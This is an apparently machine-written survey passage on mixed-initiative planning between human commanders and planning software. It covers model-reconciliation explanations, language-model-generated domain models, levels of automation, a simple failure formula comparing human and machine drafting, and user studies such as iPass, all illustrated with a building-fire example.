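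Nguyen and colleagues assume that a user is unlikely to value very different plans equally, so a varied set of plans has a better chance of including one the user likes. They don't test this on people. A larger set would improve the chances, but it would take longer to compute, and the user may not be able to inspect every plan.

If the planner knows which qualities matter but not how much, it can choose plans to suit a range of priorities. Suppose a commander cares about time and about how many firefighters the plan ties up, and scores each plan as

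*w* × minutes + (1 − *w*) × firefighters

where a lower score is better and the planner knows only that the weight *w* is somewhere between 0 and 1. A fast plan takes 10 minutes and 30 firefighters, a slow one takes 30 minutes and 10 firefighters, and a compromise takes 18 of each. If all weights are equally likely, the compromise is the best single plan, with an average score of 18 against 20 for either of the others. But if the commander can choose between two plans, the best pair is the fast plan and the slow one. Taking the better of the two at each weight gives an average of 15, while any pair that includes the compromise averages 16.4. The best plan to offer alone is therefore not in the best pair.

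Different plans can also serve as backups. Nguyen and colleagues mention web services, where it helps to have a second plan that is unlikely to fail at the same time as the first. Backups offer limited protection in the fire problem because every plan needs an engine from Station M. If the railway bridge outside the station is too low, all three plans in the table fail.

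## When the commander and the planner hold different models

Validation, reachability tests and estimates of success all check a plan against the domain model, so none of them can detect a rule that the model lacks. Suppose the commander knows that water from the hoses will turn to steam in this building and scald anyone still inside, so people must be out before the water goes on. The fire model lacks this rule, so it accepts all twenty orders of the six-step plan, including eight that put out the fire first.

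None of the earlier checks would warn the commander about those eight. The repair only adds the condition "the building is evacuated" to *extinguish*. The best plan still has six steps, but only twelve orderings of them remain valid.

The difference between the two models can also go unnoticed for a long time. If the planner happens to display one of the twelve safe orders, the commander sees nothing odd and has no reason to mention steam.

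### Who is wrong about a disputed step

A commander and a planner can disagree about a step for four reasons, and each calls for a different response.

| Case | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The model is right | The commander wants to send m1 without notifying Station M, but the crew won't leave without notice | The planner names the condition, and the commander adds the call |
| The commander is right | The planner suggests putting out the fire before the evacuation | The commander rejects the suggestion, and someone corrects the model |
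| Both are wrong | The model requires two engines and the commander wants three, but the fire needs four | Someone gets evidence from outside, such as a report from the scene |
| They differ only in preference | The planner suggests m2, and the commander prefers a1 so that m2 stays free | The planner plans again with the commander's choice as a constraint |

The software can't tell the first three cases apart because in each, the two models differ about a fact and nothing in either model shows which version is true. A model may also represent as certain something that is only likely, as in a later experiment where the flight planner treated weather forecasts as fact. The third case is especially difficult because the plan fails whichever side's version is used. If both sides make the same mistake, no disagreement arises.

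Krarup and colleagues, whose software adds the user's wish as a constraint, acknowledge that preferences could also count as part of the model, which would make the fourth case another difference between models. There is a practical reason to keep preferences separate from the model, though, because a commander can be wrong about how many engines a fire needs but can hardly be wrong about wanting to keep m2 free.

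### Explaining a plan by naming the differences

Planners traditionally justified a plan using their own model. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) calls this a "soliloquy" because it is little use to someone who has a different model in mind. In model reconciliation, the planner explains a suggestion by identifying differences between its model and the person's.

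The method treats each model as a list of conditions, effects, costs, starting facts and goals. An explanation is a set of changes to the commander's list, each of which adds or removes one item to match the planner's. It is complete if the suggested plan π is then optimal in the updated model *M̂*:

cost of π in *M̂* = cost of the best plan in *M̂*

Suppose the commander thinks that engines and rescuers can leave without notice. The planner suggests its six steps, and the commander, who expected five, sees a pointless phone call. The models differ in four conditions, one each for a1, m1, m2 and the rescuers. There are four kinds of explanation:

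| Kind | Definition | What the commander learns |
|---|---|---|
| Model patch | every difference between the models | a1 needs notice at Station A; m1, m2 and the rescuers need notice at Station M |
| Plan patch | every difference that concerns an action in the plan | m1, m2 and the rescuers need notice at Station M |
| Minimally complete | the fewest changes that make the plan optimal in the commander's model | the rescuers need notice at Station M |
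| Minimally monotonic | the fewest changes that do this and still do it whichever other differences come to light | the rescuers need notice at Station M |

One change is enough here because every plan sends the rescuers, so every plan now includes the call to Station M.

A plan patch can be longer than this and still fail to convince the commander. Suppose the commander also thinks, wrongly, that police officers already at the building can clear it by themselves. The suggested plan doesn't use the police, so the plan patch doesn't mention them. The commander learns that the suggested plan would work but still believes that a shorter one would too.

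An example from the 2017 paper shows how the last two kinds differ. A robot called Fetch must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. For someone who knows none of this, the minimally complete explanation is that the arm must be tucked before driving. If that person later learns that the torso must also be low, the plan looks wrong again, because it has no separate step for lowering the torso. The minimally monotonic explanation prevents this with two changes to the person's model: driving requires a low torso, and tucking the arm lowers it.

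Short explanations take longer to compute. The two patches only require comparing lists, but for minimally complete and minimally monotonic explanations, the software searches through the models between the commander's and the planner's. Ten differences give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such models, and testing one means finding the cost of its best plan. On four block-stacking problems with about ten differences each, minimally complete explanations had two or three changes and took between 12 seconds and two minutes. Minimally monotonic ones had three to five changes and took 5 to 18 minutes. On one problem, the search for a minimally complete explanation took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten.

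A faster version replaces the search for the best plan with a few simple tests, but it can stop before the explanation is complete. On two delivery problems, it returned three changes when a complete explanation needed five. Grover and colleagues chose minimally complete explanations for RADAR. In iPass, they used plan patches because students needed quick answers, though the students rarely opened the explanations.

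Several explanations can tie for shortest, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) cites evidence that users value equally short ones differently. If the burning building is empty and only the engines matter, any two of the three rules about notice for engines will justify the planner's call to Station M. If the plan sends m1 and m2, the commander would presumably rather hear about those two than about a1.

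### Tests with people

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), a second paper with the same main title, tested these explanations in a mock search-and-rescue mission. In the first study, 22 people played a robot inside a damaged building and explained its routes to a teammate with an outdated map. Participants who could explain as they liked mostly marked every difference between the maps, while those told to use as little information as possible mostly gave minimally complete explanations.

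In the second study, 27 people played the commander and judged whether each of the robot's routes was the best available or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a right answer, and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 if they asked for an explanation. Most people who asked for an explanation then judged the route correctly, and most said their trust in the robot had grown. The study shows that people can follow such explanations, but it does not show whether they would notice a false one, because the robot's map was always right.

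A planner can also avoid explaining by choosing a plan that already looks best to the person. In the same study, such routes had an average cost of 16 for the robot, compared with 5.5 for its own best routes, which took 2.5 changes to explain. People still asked for an explanation about a third of the time.

### The commander's right to reject a change

Every change in these explanations moves the commander's model towards the planner's, which is a problem when the commander is right. If the planner suggests putting out the fire before the evacuation, the minimally complete explanation is that *extinguish* does not require an empty building. A commander who accepted this would give up the rule that keeps people from being scalded.

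RADAR therefore lets the commander approve or reject each change separately. In a demonstration, the commander's model doesn't require anyone to notify a fire chief. RADAR reports two rules missing from that model: a chief needs notice before big engines leave and before rescuers leave. The commander accepts the rule for rescuers and rejects the one for engines. RADAR then plans again with the revised model, and the new plan needs no explanation.

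Rejecting a change also affects later checks. Once the rule for engines is removed, validation will pass any plan that sends an engine without notice. If the commander was wrong, the planner no longer has the condition that would have exposed the mistake. It seems sensible to keep a rejected rule on record and limit the rejection to the current incident until someone has looked into it.

The right to reject also works only if the planner knows accurately what the commander believes. Chakraborti and colleagues assumed in 2017 that the planner had the commander's full model, although in practice the planner would have to learn it. For iPass, Grover and colleagues assumed that students knew none of the rules. If the planner doesn't know that the commander's model includes the steam rule, the two models look identical to the planner, its explanation is empty, and the commander has nothing to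 reject. The commander must then be able to add a rule without a prompt from the planner. Grover and colleagues list such updates among the features a system like RADAR should support.

### "Why not this instead?"

RADAR's explanations compare the suggested plan with every possible alternative, but a commander often has one alternative in mind. In *RADAR-X*, the user enters that alternative, which may be only a few steps in a certain order. The planner then looks for the smallest set of changes to the user's model that would rule out every plan containing those steps.

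In the small-fire demonstration, the chief's four proposed steps contained two conflicts. The planner took 51 seconds to answer that the social media post rules out addressing the media. That conflict is enough to refute the proposal, but the answer omits the conflict between the two sizes of engine, so if the chief drops the post and asks again, the planner will reject the proposal again. The planner can also use the question to infer what the chief wants and revise its plan, in any of the three modes described above.

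The evaluation tested the explanations on 35 students, using a simple delivery problem. Each student had to pass a quiz on the rules and choose a plan before seeing the software's suggestion. The researchers had withheld two rules, so the suggestion looked invalid to everyone. Thirty-two students asked for an explanation. Twenty of them asked why the software had chosen its plan over all others, and they received both missing rules at once. The other twelve asked why it had not chosen theirs. They received the missing rule that their plan broke, and the second rule only if they asked for more.

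Among students who received the rules one at a time, 83% accepted the suggestion, compared with 42% of those who received both together. This suggests that smaller pieces are easier to absorb, but the evidence is weak because the groups were tiny and students chose which question to ask, so the groups may have differed from the start. The software's model was also always correct by design, so accepting was the right response. If the missing rule had been the commander's steam rule, the same method would have led about twice as many people to agree to a dangerous plan.

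### Where domain models come from

Experts usually write domain models by hand, a process that *Generating Domain Models for Automated Planning from Natural Language Descriptions* describes as complex and prone to errors. An expert can forget to include a rule because it is second nature, as the steam rule might be to a fire officer.

Software can also learn a model from past cases or update one when an action fails, and Grover and colleagues mention both as options for RADAR. But records can be misleading too, because they may not distinguish a requirement from a habit. Suppose that in ten recorded fires the building was always empty before the water went on. The software could conclude that *extinguish* requires an empty building, but the records would look the same if crews just worked in that order out of habit. Only a fire that someone put out safely with people inside would show that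 the condition is unnecessary.

Language models offer a third source of domain models. Liu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning*, had GPT-5-mini write models for ten standard planning domains. A conventional planner then found plans for 71% of the test problems when the language model wrote each domain model in one pass, and for 93% when the language model revised the domain model using feedback. On the most complicated domain, with 109 conditions and effects, the figures were 0% and 33%. The revised models contained 99% of the true conditions and 97% of the true effects.

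Even at 99%, a model with a hundred conditions still lacks one, and it may be the one about the empty building. The solving rate cannot show this, because it counts any plan that the planner finds in the written model, and a missing condition only makes plans easier to find. The revision process can also miss the omission, because it stops as soon as a planner finds a plan for one sample problem, and a planner would find one immediately in the fire model without the steam rule.

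A better test is to carry out the plans under the true rules. Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026), in *PDDLCoder*, did this in simulation for 106 problems from four domains:

| Language model | No usable model, or no plan | Plan found, but it failed | Plan worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 2 | 9 | 95 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 10 | 31 | 65 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 29 | 21 | 56 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 46 | 49 | 11 |

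The failures in the middle column are the dangerous ones, because the planner has approved the plan. They made up 9% of the plans found with DeepSeek's models and 82% of those found with Qwen's. A few may come from translating plans into the simulator's terms, which spoiled about 2% of correct plans. Typical errors resembled the fire example. When a robot had to sort rings on pegs, language models often left out the rule that the robot cannot take a ring from underneath another. A second call to the language model, which compared each plan with the plain-language description of the task, caught many such errors. Without this check, DeepSeek's failed plans rose from 9 to 28.

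Not every test finds silent failures. In *AlgoPilot* (2026), the language model GLM-5 solved only 47–55% of its planning tasks, but none of its failures was a valid plan for the wrong problem. In each failure, the planning model was missing, malformed or unsolvable, which a commander would notice immediately. By contrast, *ALPSBench* found that the nine language models it tested wrote correct syntax and produced executable plans, but these plans rarely worked in the true model. Syntax errors matter less because a parser finds them. *SPAR* (2025) found that most syntax errors in planning models written for aerial robots occurred in complex domains.

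Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026), in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, distinguish models that allow too much from models that allow too little. They score a written model as

½ × (share of correct plans that the model accepts + share of the model's own plans that are correct)

Among six-step plans, the fire model without the steam rule allows all twelve correct plans, but only twelve of the twenty it allows are correct. Its score is the average of these two shares, ½ × (1 + 0.6) = 0.8. A model with an unnecessary rule would instead lose points on the first share, because it would exclude some correct plans.

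Over 160 attempts in eight domains, GPT-5-mini wrote only 17 perfect planning models without feedback and 35 with the most helpful kind. The smaller GPT-5-nano did better, with 30 and 46. The feedback listed correct plans that the planning model rejected, or landmarks that its plans skipped. Neither kind would reveal the missing steam rule, because the omission affects only the order of actions. The planning model still accepts every correct plan, and all its plans include the evacuation.

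Language models are more dependable when an expert has already written the domain model and they only have to translate a goal. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) tested six models from 2025 on 90 requests, half of which the planner's language could not express. The models handled 92–96% correctly. Their most common mistake was to write a goal for an inexpressible request, which each did for two to four of the 45. In the fire problem, "Get everyone out before the water goes on" is inexpressible because a goal lists only what must be true at the end. A translation that said "the building is evacuated and the fire is out" would look right but omit the requirement that the evacuation come first.

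Vallati, Barták and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Knowledge Engineering for Planning and Scheduling in the LLM Era* that human experts and external validators remain indispensable for safety-related uses. A validator can't supply the steam rule, so the expert has to. Experts may find it easier to criticise plans than to read a list of conditions, so the planner could show the commander several different plans that its model accepts and ask whether any would go wrong. In the fire problem, three orders drawn at random from the twenty would include at least one dangerous one about four times in five.

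## Ways to divide the drafting, and the argument for each

Who writes the first draft of a plan affects which mistakes it contains and how likely anyone is to notice them. A commander can criticise a plan the software has written, or write the plan and let the software look for mistakes. Both arrangements can use the same validator, search and domain model, and both leave the final decision to the commander.

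### Four divisions

In the fire problem, the four main ways to divide the work look like this:

| Division | What the commander does | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|
| The person drafts and the planner checks | proposes to notify Station A, send a1 and send m1 | points out that Station M has no notice |
| The person sets constraints and the planner searches | asks for the evacuation to come before the water and for m2 to stay in reserve | returns a seven-step plan that does both |
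| The planner drafts unasked and the person approves | orders the plan, rejects it or sends it back | displays a six-step plan as soon as the alarm comes in |
| Both edit one plan | replaces m2 with a1 | adds the call to Station A, which the commander may move |

RADAR and iPass mostly fit the first row, although both also suggest steps. Krarup and colleagues' software, which replans after each question from the user, fits the second.

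Approving a machine's draft has become common in programming. In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) describe the "plan mode" of coding agents, which are language models that edit software on their own. When a developer asks for a feature, the agent reads the existing code and drafts a plan, which the developer can correct before the agent edits anything.

O-Plan's shared agenda was an early form of joint editing. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) describes a newer form, which shows the plan as a graph. The user can change steps and links by hand, or select part of the graph and describe a change in words for the language model to make to that part only. *Plover* (2026), a system for agents that operate a computer's graphical interface, keeps the steps already executed and can revise one remaining step, a short run of them or all of them.

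### Levels of automation

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, often place such arrangements on a scale that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978. At degree 1, the person does everything. The computer offers all the options at degree 2, a few at degree 3 and one at degree 4. At degree 5, it carries out its choice if the person approves, and at degree 6, it does so unless the person vetoes it in time. From degree 7 up, it acts alone and tells the person less and less.

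Planning software may do most of the analysis and none of the deciding, so a single number describes it poorly. Later researchers rated four stages separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Grover and colleagues put RADAR at degree 7 for displaying landmarks, which is analysis, but at 3 or 4 for choosing steps and at 1 for carrying them out. A planner that drafts the whole plan and waits for approval would be at degree 5 for choosing.

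Letting AI choose actions, rather than only analyse information, may make its failures more harmful. The "lumberjack effect" is the prediction that more automation improves results while it works as intended but makes its failures worse, just as a taller tree falls further. In laboratory experiments, the damage was greatest when automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. But Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the prediction on expert operators in a full nuclear plant simulator and reported no such trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment had not properly tested the effect. It is therefore unclear how far the laboratory result applies to experienced commanders.

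Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, use a newer scale based on the user's role:

| Role | What the user does | Closest division |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | plans the work and calls on the agent for help | the person drafts and the planner checks |
| Collaborator | edits the plan and shares the work | both edit one plan |
| Consultant | reviews the agent's plan and asks for changes | the planner drafts and the person approves |
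| Approver | helps when the agent is stuck and signs off consequential actions | none |
| Observer | watches, and can only shut the agent off | none |

The names of Feng and colleagues' levels can mislead. Their "approver" sees the plan but isn't asked about it, so a commander who approves whole plans is closer to their "consultant". They have no separate level for setting constraints.

The division can also change during a task. In *A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy*, Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib (2026) treat who holds the initiative as part of the planning problem. If the person's attention is fading, the software can wait, ask for confirmation or, unlike RADAR, go ahead alone.

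### The case for a human draft

The case for having the commander write the plan rests on five premises.

One argument for having a person draft the plan is that the planner's domain model is incomplete. Kirkpatrick, Dilkina and Havens, in a paper for Ferguson, Hayes and Sullivan's *Workshop on Mixed-Initiative Planning and Scheduling* (2005), give three reasons why a rule might be missing. It may be so specialised that the modellers forget it until they see a "solution" that breaks it, the modelling language may be unable to express it, or it may have too many variations to write down. But the first reason favours letting the planner draft, because people need to see a plan that breaks the rule. A commander who always writes the plan may never see the planner put the water on before the evacuation, so the steam rule stays out of the model. Kirkpatrick and colleagues want the user to add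 the missing constraint and ask for a new solution, and they don't recommend human drafting as the remedy.

The argument also assumes that the commander knows things the model doesn't. One of the ten software practitioners whom Felder and colleagues interviewed said that some constraints existed only "in someone's head". But that person may not be the one drafting. Another practitioner's agent produced a plan that a network restriction made impossible, and the restriction was recorded deep in another team's wiki. Similarly, a commander new to the district may not know about a low railway bridge. This assumption is most likely to hold for experienced commanders on familiar ground.

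The planner is then supposed to catch the commander's mistakes, but a validator catches only those that break a rule in its model. Language models aren't limited to fixed rules, but they can still miss omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found the same weakness in language models that check clinical notes, and none of the five kinds of remedy it tested made them usable for finding omissions in individual notes.

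Another argument for having the commander draft is that choosing a step means thinking about what it needs, which keeps attention on the plan's weak points. Reading a plan carelessly is easier. Six of the ten practitioners skimmed plans, limited their reading time or approved plans without careful review, and one had got into the habit of pressing "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". This shows that review can be shallow, but it doesn't show that people draft carefully. A commander busy entering each phone call may have less attention left for judging whether two engines are enough. The practitioners also had less reason to be careful than a fire commander does, because they could often undo the work or inspect the result later.

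Better tools may improve review. Felder and colleagues' system, Waypoint, has the agent list its assumptions and the evidence for each, and lets the developer challenge them one by one. In a trial with 16 developers, more of their requests were about what the software should do and how to test it when they used Waypoint than when they used the agents' ordinary plan modes. They reported more control over the work, but reviewing took longer.

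The last premise is that whoever answers for a plan should shape it. Feng and colleagues consider the "operator" level well suited to high-stakes expert work, partly because it avoids disputes about accountability. Responsibility gives the commander a claim to decide, but it doesn't improve the plan. For high-stakes work, Kirkpatrick and colleagues ask for close scrutiny, explanations and final human approval, none of which requires the commander to write any steps. The premise does rule out approval as a formality, because a commander who signs an unread plan takes the blame without having had any control. Of the five premises, only this one would still matter if machine drafts were known to be more reliable.

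### The case for a machine draft

Speed is the most obvious advantage. The preface to the 2005 workshop describes planning by large teams of experts as expensive, slow, prone to error and hard to scale to complex situations. A planner can draft the six-step fire plan almost instantly, but the commander still has to review it, and reading six steps carefully may take nearly as long as writing them. The saving should be larger for a sixty-step plan, but people are also less likely to read one closely. The developers studied in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) accepted a similar trade-off, spending time planning with the agent to reduce later review and repair.

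A planner can also compare every combination of engines, while a commander may settle for the first plan that works. But a wider search is more likely to find plans that work only because the model leaves something out. Suppose the modellers forgot that crews at Station M need notice. The best plan would then appear to have five steps instead of six, and a planner that minimises steps would always leave out the call. A commander who phones ahead from habit would include it. Missing conditions make bad plans look shorter than they are, so a planner that is better at finding short plans will find these bad plans more reliably.

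The third advantage is that a conventional planner cannot leave out a condition that is in its model. Language models are less dependable in this respect. One practitioner had seen an agent explain the requirements correctly and then omit them from the code. Felder and colleagues also cite an analysis of 16,991 attempts by programming agents, in which the agents often departed from the plans they had been given. In the same analysis, a poor plan led to worse results than no plan.

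### The case for constraints and for joint editing

Setting constraints lets the commander contribute knowledge without writing every step. The commander can say "Evacuate before the water goes on" and leave the planner to work out the rest. But the commander has to think of the constraint, and a planner that returns only one plan may not prompt them to. A language model may not ask about it either. Felder and colleagues cite research showing that such models ask fewer clarifying questions than people do and often leave gaps in a request unresolved.

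Joint editing lets either side contribute whenever it has something to add. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system in which users edit an agent's plan before it starts work. It hypothesizes that this will clear up ambiguous requests, bring in the user's knowledge and reduce the need to watch the agent later. According to *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), earlier research on explicit planning stages is mixed. They can make a task clearer and the agent easier to steer, but they can also add to the user's mental effort.

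Sharing a plan also creates handovers, which Jiang and Arkin identify as a weak point in teamwork. They mention a patient in Florida whose surgeons amputated the wrong leg after a miscommunicated handover. In the fire problem, the planner might add the call to Station M and mark the plan complete, while the commander assumes the call has been placed. Nobody would phone, and m1 would stay at the station. Marking each step with its author and status would help prevent this.

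### A simple account of failure

Three quantities are enough to compare human and machine drafting. Let *p* be the share of first drafts with a flaw that would make the plan fail. Let *c* be the share of those flaws that the checker catches and mends, and *h* the share of good drafts that review spoils. The share of plans that fail is

*F* = *p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*h*

Flawed drafts that pass review contribute *p*(1 − *c*), and good drafts that review ruins contribute (1 − *p*)*h*. For example, a commander reviewing a machine's plan might swap m1 for an engine on a flooded road, or a planner reviewing a commander's plan might suggest a worse order that the commander accepts.

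The formula has the same structure as one for breast cancer screening in Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*. There, software marks suspicious features on an X-ray and a person makes the decision. The chance of missing a cancer is the average of the person's failure rates when the software succeeds and when it fails, weighted by how often each happens.

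Some invented numbers show how the terms interact:

| Arrangement | *p* | *c* | *h* | Plans that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human draft, planner checks | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0 | 15.6% |
| Machine draft, person reviews | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0 | 12.0% |
| Machine draft, person reviews and spoils some good drafts | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 16.3% |
| Machine draft, no review | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 15.0% |

Out of 1,000 human drafts, 300 have a flaw. The planner fixes 144 of them, so 156 plans fail. Out of 1,000 machine drafts, only 150 have a flaw, so although the commander fixes just 30, fewer plans fail (120). If the commander also spoils one good draft in twenty, about 42 more plans fail, bringing the total to about 162. Human drafting therefore leads to fewer failures once *h*, the share of good drafts the commander spoils, passes about 0.042.

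In the third row, the drafts would fail less often without review. Review reduces failures only if *pc* is greater than (1 − *p*)*h*, so here *h* must be below about 0.035. Better drafts make this condition harder to meet. With *p* at 0.05 and the same reviewer, 8.75% of plans would fail with review and 5% without it. Strigini and colleagues note that a better machine cannot push the failure rate below *h* unless the person's behaviour also changes. Feng and colleagues also accept that people may introduce errors when the information is too complex for them to follow. One way to lower *h* while leaving the decision with the commander is to validate each change the commander makes to a machine draft.

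The three quantities also affect one another. Strigini and colleagues warn that people may become less attentive as software improves. If better software cut *p* from 0.15 to 0.14 but the commander's *c* fell from 0.20 to 0.10, failures would rise from 12% to 12.6%. Real values for these quantities can only come from experiments.

### Shared blind spots

The value of *c* depends on whether the checker has information that the drafter lacks. The 0.48 for human drafting could arise if 60% of the commander's flaws break a rule in the model and the planner fixes 80% of those (0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48). The planner would miss the other 40% because they break rules that aren't in the model. Even a perfect check against this model would raise *c* only to 0.60.

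Now suppose the commander helped to write the model. The rules the commander overlooks while drafting are then more likely to be missing from the model too. If 70% of the flaws fall outside the model, *c* drops to 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and 22.8% of plans fail, even though the commander is no more careless than before and the validator works just as well.

The problem is worse when a conventional planner drafts the plan. Its plans satisfy every rule in its model, so all their flaws involve things the model doesn't capture, and validating them against the same model finds nothing. Only someone who knows what the model leaves out can raise *c* above zero. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) makes a similar argument about programming, where one language model often reviews another's code with no separate statement of what the code should do. A second checker with the same blind spots as the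 first catches few extra errors.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) gives bounds on how often two checkers are both wrong. The rate can't exceed the better checker's error rate, and it is at least the product of their error rates unless they tend to err on different cases. Suppose two people review the machine's draft and each misses 80% of the flaws. Together they miss between 64% and 80%, so a second reviewer lowers the failure rate from 12% to 9.6% at best, and may not lower it at all. When both approve a plan, their agreement doesn't show whether the plan is sound or they have missed the same flaw.

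Using different language models helps somewhat, as Litvak's pooled result of 93 errors suggests. But *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. A person brings a different kind of knowledge, but people and software can still find the same cases hard. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the example of breast lesions that are difficult for both radiologists and AI, and proposes that hospitals record whether clinicians and language models err on the same cases. Similarly, a fire service could check old plans to see whether its officers and its planner overlook the same rules.

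Such a record would also show which improvements to the planner are worth making. In an example by Strigini and colleagues, with made-up but realistic numbers, 90% of cancers are easy to spot. Cutting the software's misses on these to a tenth lowers the overall failure rate only from 18.9% to 18.7%, because readers find most of them anyway. The same improvement on the difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%. Similarly, giving the fire planner a rule that every commander already knows would do little for a draft that a commander reviews. Adding the steam rule would help more if many commanders don't know it.

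## Experiments on checks and suggestions while a person drafts

Planning researchers have mostly tested whether people like software that checks their drafts and whether they work faster with it. Medical researchers have also counted the errors that remain, and in one trial they followed up with patients to see whether the treatment had worked.

### The first RADAR survey

Vadlamudi and colleagues asked seven people ten questions about the 2016 version of RADAR. All seven found the alerts relevant and said the alerts improved their awareness of the situation. Six preferred early alerts to replanning after a failure, and six felt in control of the planning. One said the alerts got in the way. Satisfaction averaged 7.14 on a scale of 1 to 10.

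People disagreed most about whether an alert should stop a plan from going out or only warn the user. Four wanted it to stop the plan and three wanted a warning. Vadlamudi and colleagues suggest that the system could learn when to let a user proceed despite an alert.

The better choice depends on how good the domain model is. A block prevents a useless order if the commander has forgotten to notify Station M, but it holds back an engine that is ready to leave if the commander has already reached m1's crew by radio.

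The survey shows very little about either option. With seven people, a 4 to 3 split is compatible with anywhere from 18% to 90% of users wanting a block (the exact 95% interval). Even a unanimous answer is compatible with a true share as low as 59%. The survey also had no comparison group, and it recorded opinions about the alerts without testing whether they improved anyone's plan.

### Degree plans with iPass

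A proper test of RADAR would need fire chiefs, who are scarce and busy. Grover and colleagues considered training novices, but thought this would be expensive and would represent expert behaviour poorly. They chose degree planning, a task that graduate students already know. A valid plan needed 30 credits, including three courses in a specialisation and two research courses. It also needed a committee chair from that specialisation and a thesis defence in the last semester. Some preparatory courses had to come first and earned no credit.

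Grover and colleagues recruited 59 students and lost three to a software error. Eighteen of the remaining 56 had submitted a real degree plan before. Each participant was paid $15 for an hour's work and had 20 minutes to build a plan for each of two invented students. The researchers assigned participants in rotation to one of four conditions: no support, validation only, suggestions only, or both. Each condition had 13 to 15 participants. Those who could get suggestions could also ask for explanations. Participants in all four conditions had the yes-or-no correctness check.

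The researchers had made five predictions:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Either kind of support shortens planning, and both together shorten it most | Partly confirmed: students with both were faster than those with none (*p* < 0.05 for the first plan, *p* < 0.01 for the second), but no other difference was significant |
| Satisfaction with the final plan rises in the same order | Fewest students were happy without support; six were happy with validation, and half with suggestions or with both |
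| Satisfaction with the software's feedback rises in the same order | Lowest without support; validation alone tied with both, though more students agreed strongly when they had both |
| The time saved on the second plan is smallest without support, then rises from validation to suggestions to both | Partly confirmed: smallest without support, but largest with validation (*p* < 0.1) and with both (*p* < 0.01) |
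| Support helps inexperienced students more | Not confirmed: experience made no significant difference to planning time |

The average times appear only in a chart and include the time students spent on a feedback form. The significance levels show that the two functions together probably saved time, but not whether they saved enough to matter.

Students with both functions were not significantly faster than students with only one, so there is no firm evidence that the second function added anything. Grover and colleagues concluded that students needed both, because neither alone produced a significant time saving. That doesn't follow, because validation alone could save a useful amount of time without the difference being statistically significant. With 14 people in each group, a comparison at the usual 5% threshold has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about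 1.1 standard deviations.

The results on satisfaction are no stronger. Seven students in a group of 14 were happy with their plans, one more than the six who were happy when they had only validation.

Students with access to suggestions asked for them about four times on average, then deleted many of the suggested steps and added others. The planner's suggestions already satisfied the rules, so Grover and colleagues attribute the deletions to preferences the planner didn't account for. They also think having a plan to edit made students faster and happier, even when the students changed much of it.

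Students rarely requested explanations, averaging 0.14 requests with suggestions alone and 0.91 with both functions. The researchers had expected explanations to teach the rules and so help students make the second plan faster. They think validation did this instead, by showing students each error as they made it. In written comments, students tended to prefer validation because it helped when they were stuck, but this preference was not statistically significant.

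### Why iPass could not measure reliability

Students could submit a plan only after it passed the correctness check. Every submitted plan therefore obeyed all the rules, whichever support the student had, so comparing errors in the submitted plans would have shown no difference between the groups.

Many students without support never produced a valid plan, presumably because they ran out of time. This is the study's closest result to a measure of plan quality, but Grover and colleagues don't report how many students failed in each group. Those numbers would have been more useful than the average times. They would also have shown whether the time limit hid part of the benefit of support, since a student stopped at 20 minutes might have needed 40.

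Even a count of valid plans would not have measured reliability. The software's rules were correct by design, so the study had no equivalent of the missing steam rule, and nobody took the courses to see whether the plans worked. The students also built their plans from scratch, so the study tested help with the proposed and undecided parts of a plan but not with replanning after an order had gone out.

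The students were also weak stand-ins for experts. The paper's abstract calls the unsupported group "expert human planners", but the study's rules differed so much from the university's that the software assumed students knew none of them. Among students who had only suggestions, the inexperienced ones were faster, perhaps because the experienced ones spent time on plans that the real university would have accepted. A fire commander who already knows the rules might benefit less from validation than these students did, or might benefit mainly when tired or overloaded.

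*iPass* (Grover, Sengupta and colleagues, 2019), a shorter account of the experiment, claimed only "partial validation" of this kind of support. *RADAR-X*, a later paper from the same laboratory, cited *iPass* in its survey of related work as showing that such systems can improve the quality of decisions. That claim goes beyond what the experiment measured.

Other experiments did measure whether the plans were correct. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), 23 people solved a planning problem alone and 22 others first saw a plan suggested by Instruct-GPT3, an early language model. The second group's plans were slightly more accurate, and the groups did not differ significantly in time or mental effort. Four of the 22 thought the suggestion was correct, and two of them submitted it as their own plan. A later version of the paper repeated the comparison with GPT-4 and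 97 people, and warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily.

### Software that criticises a diagnosis

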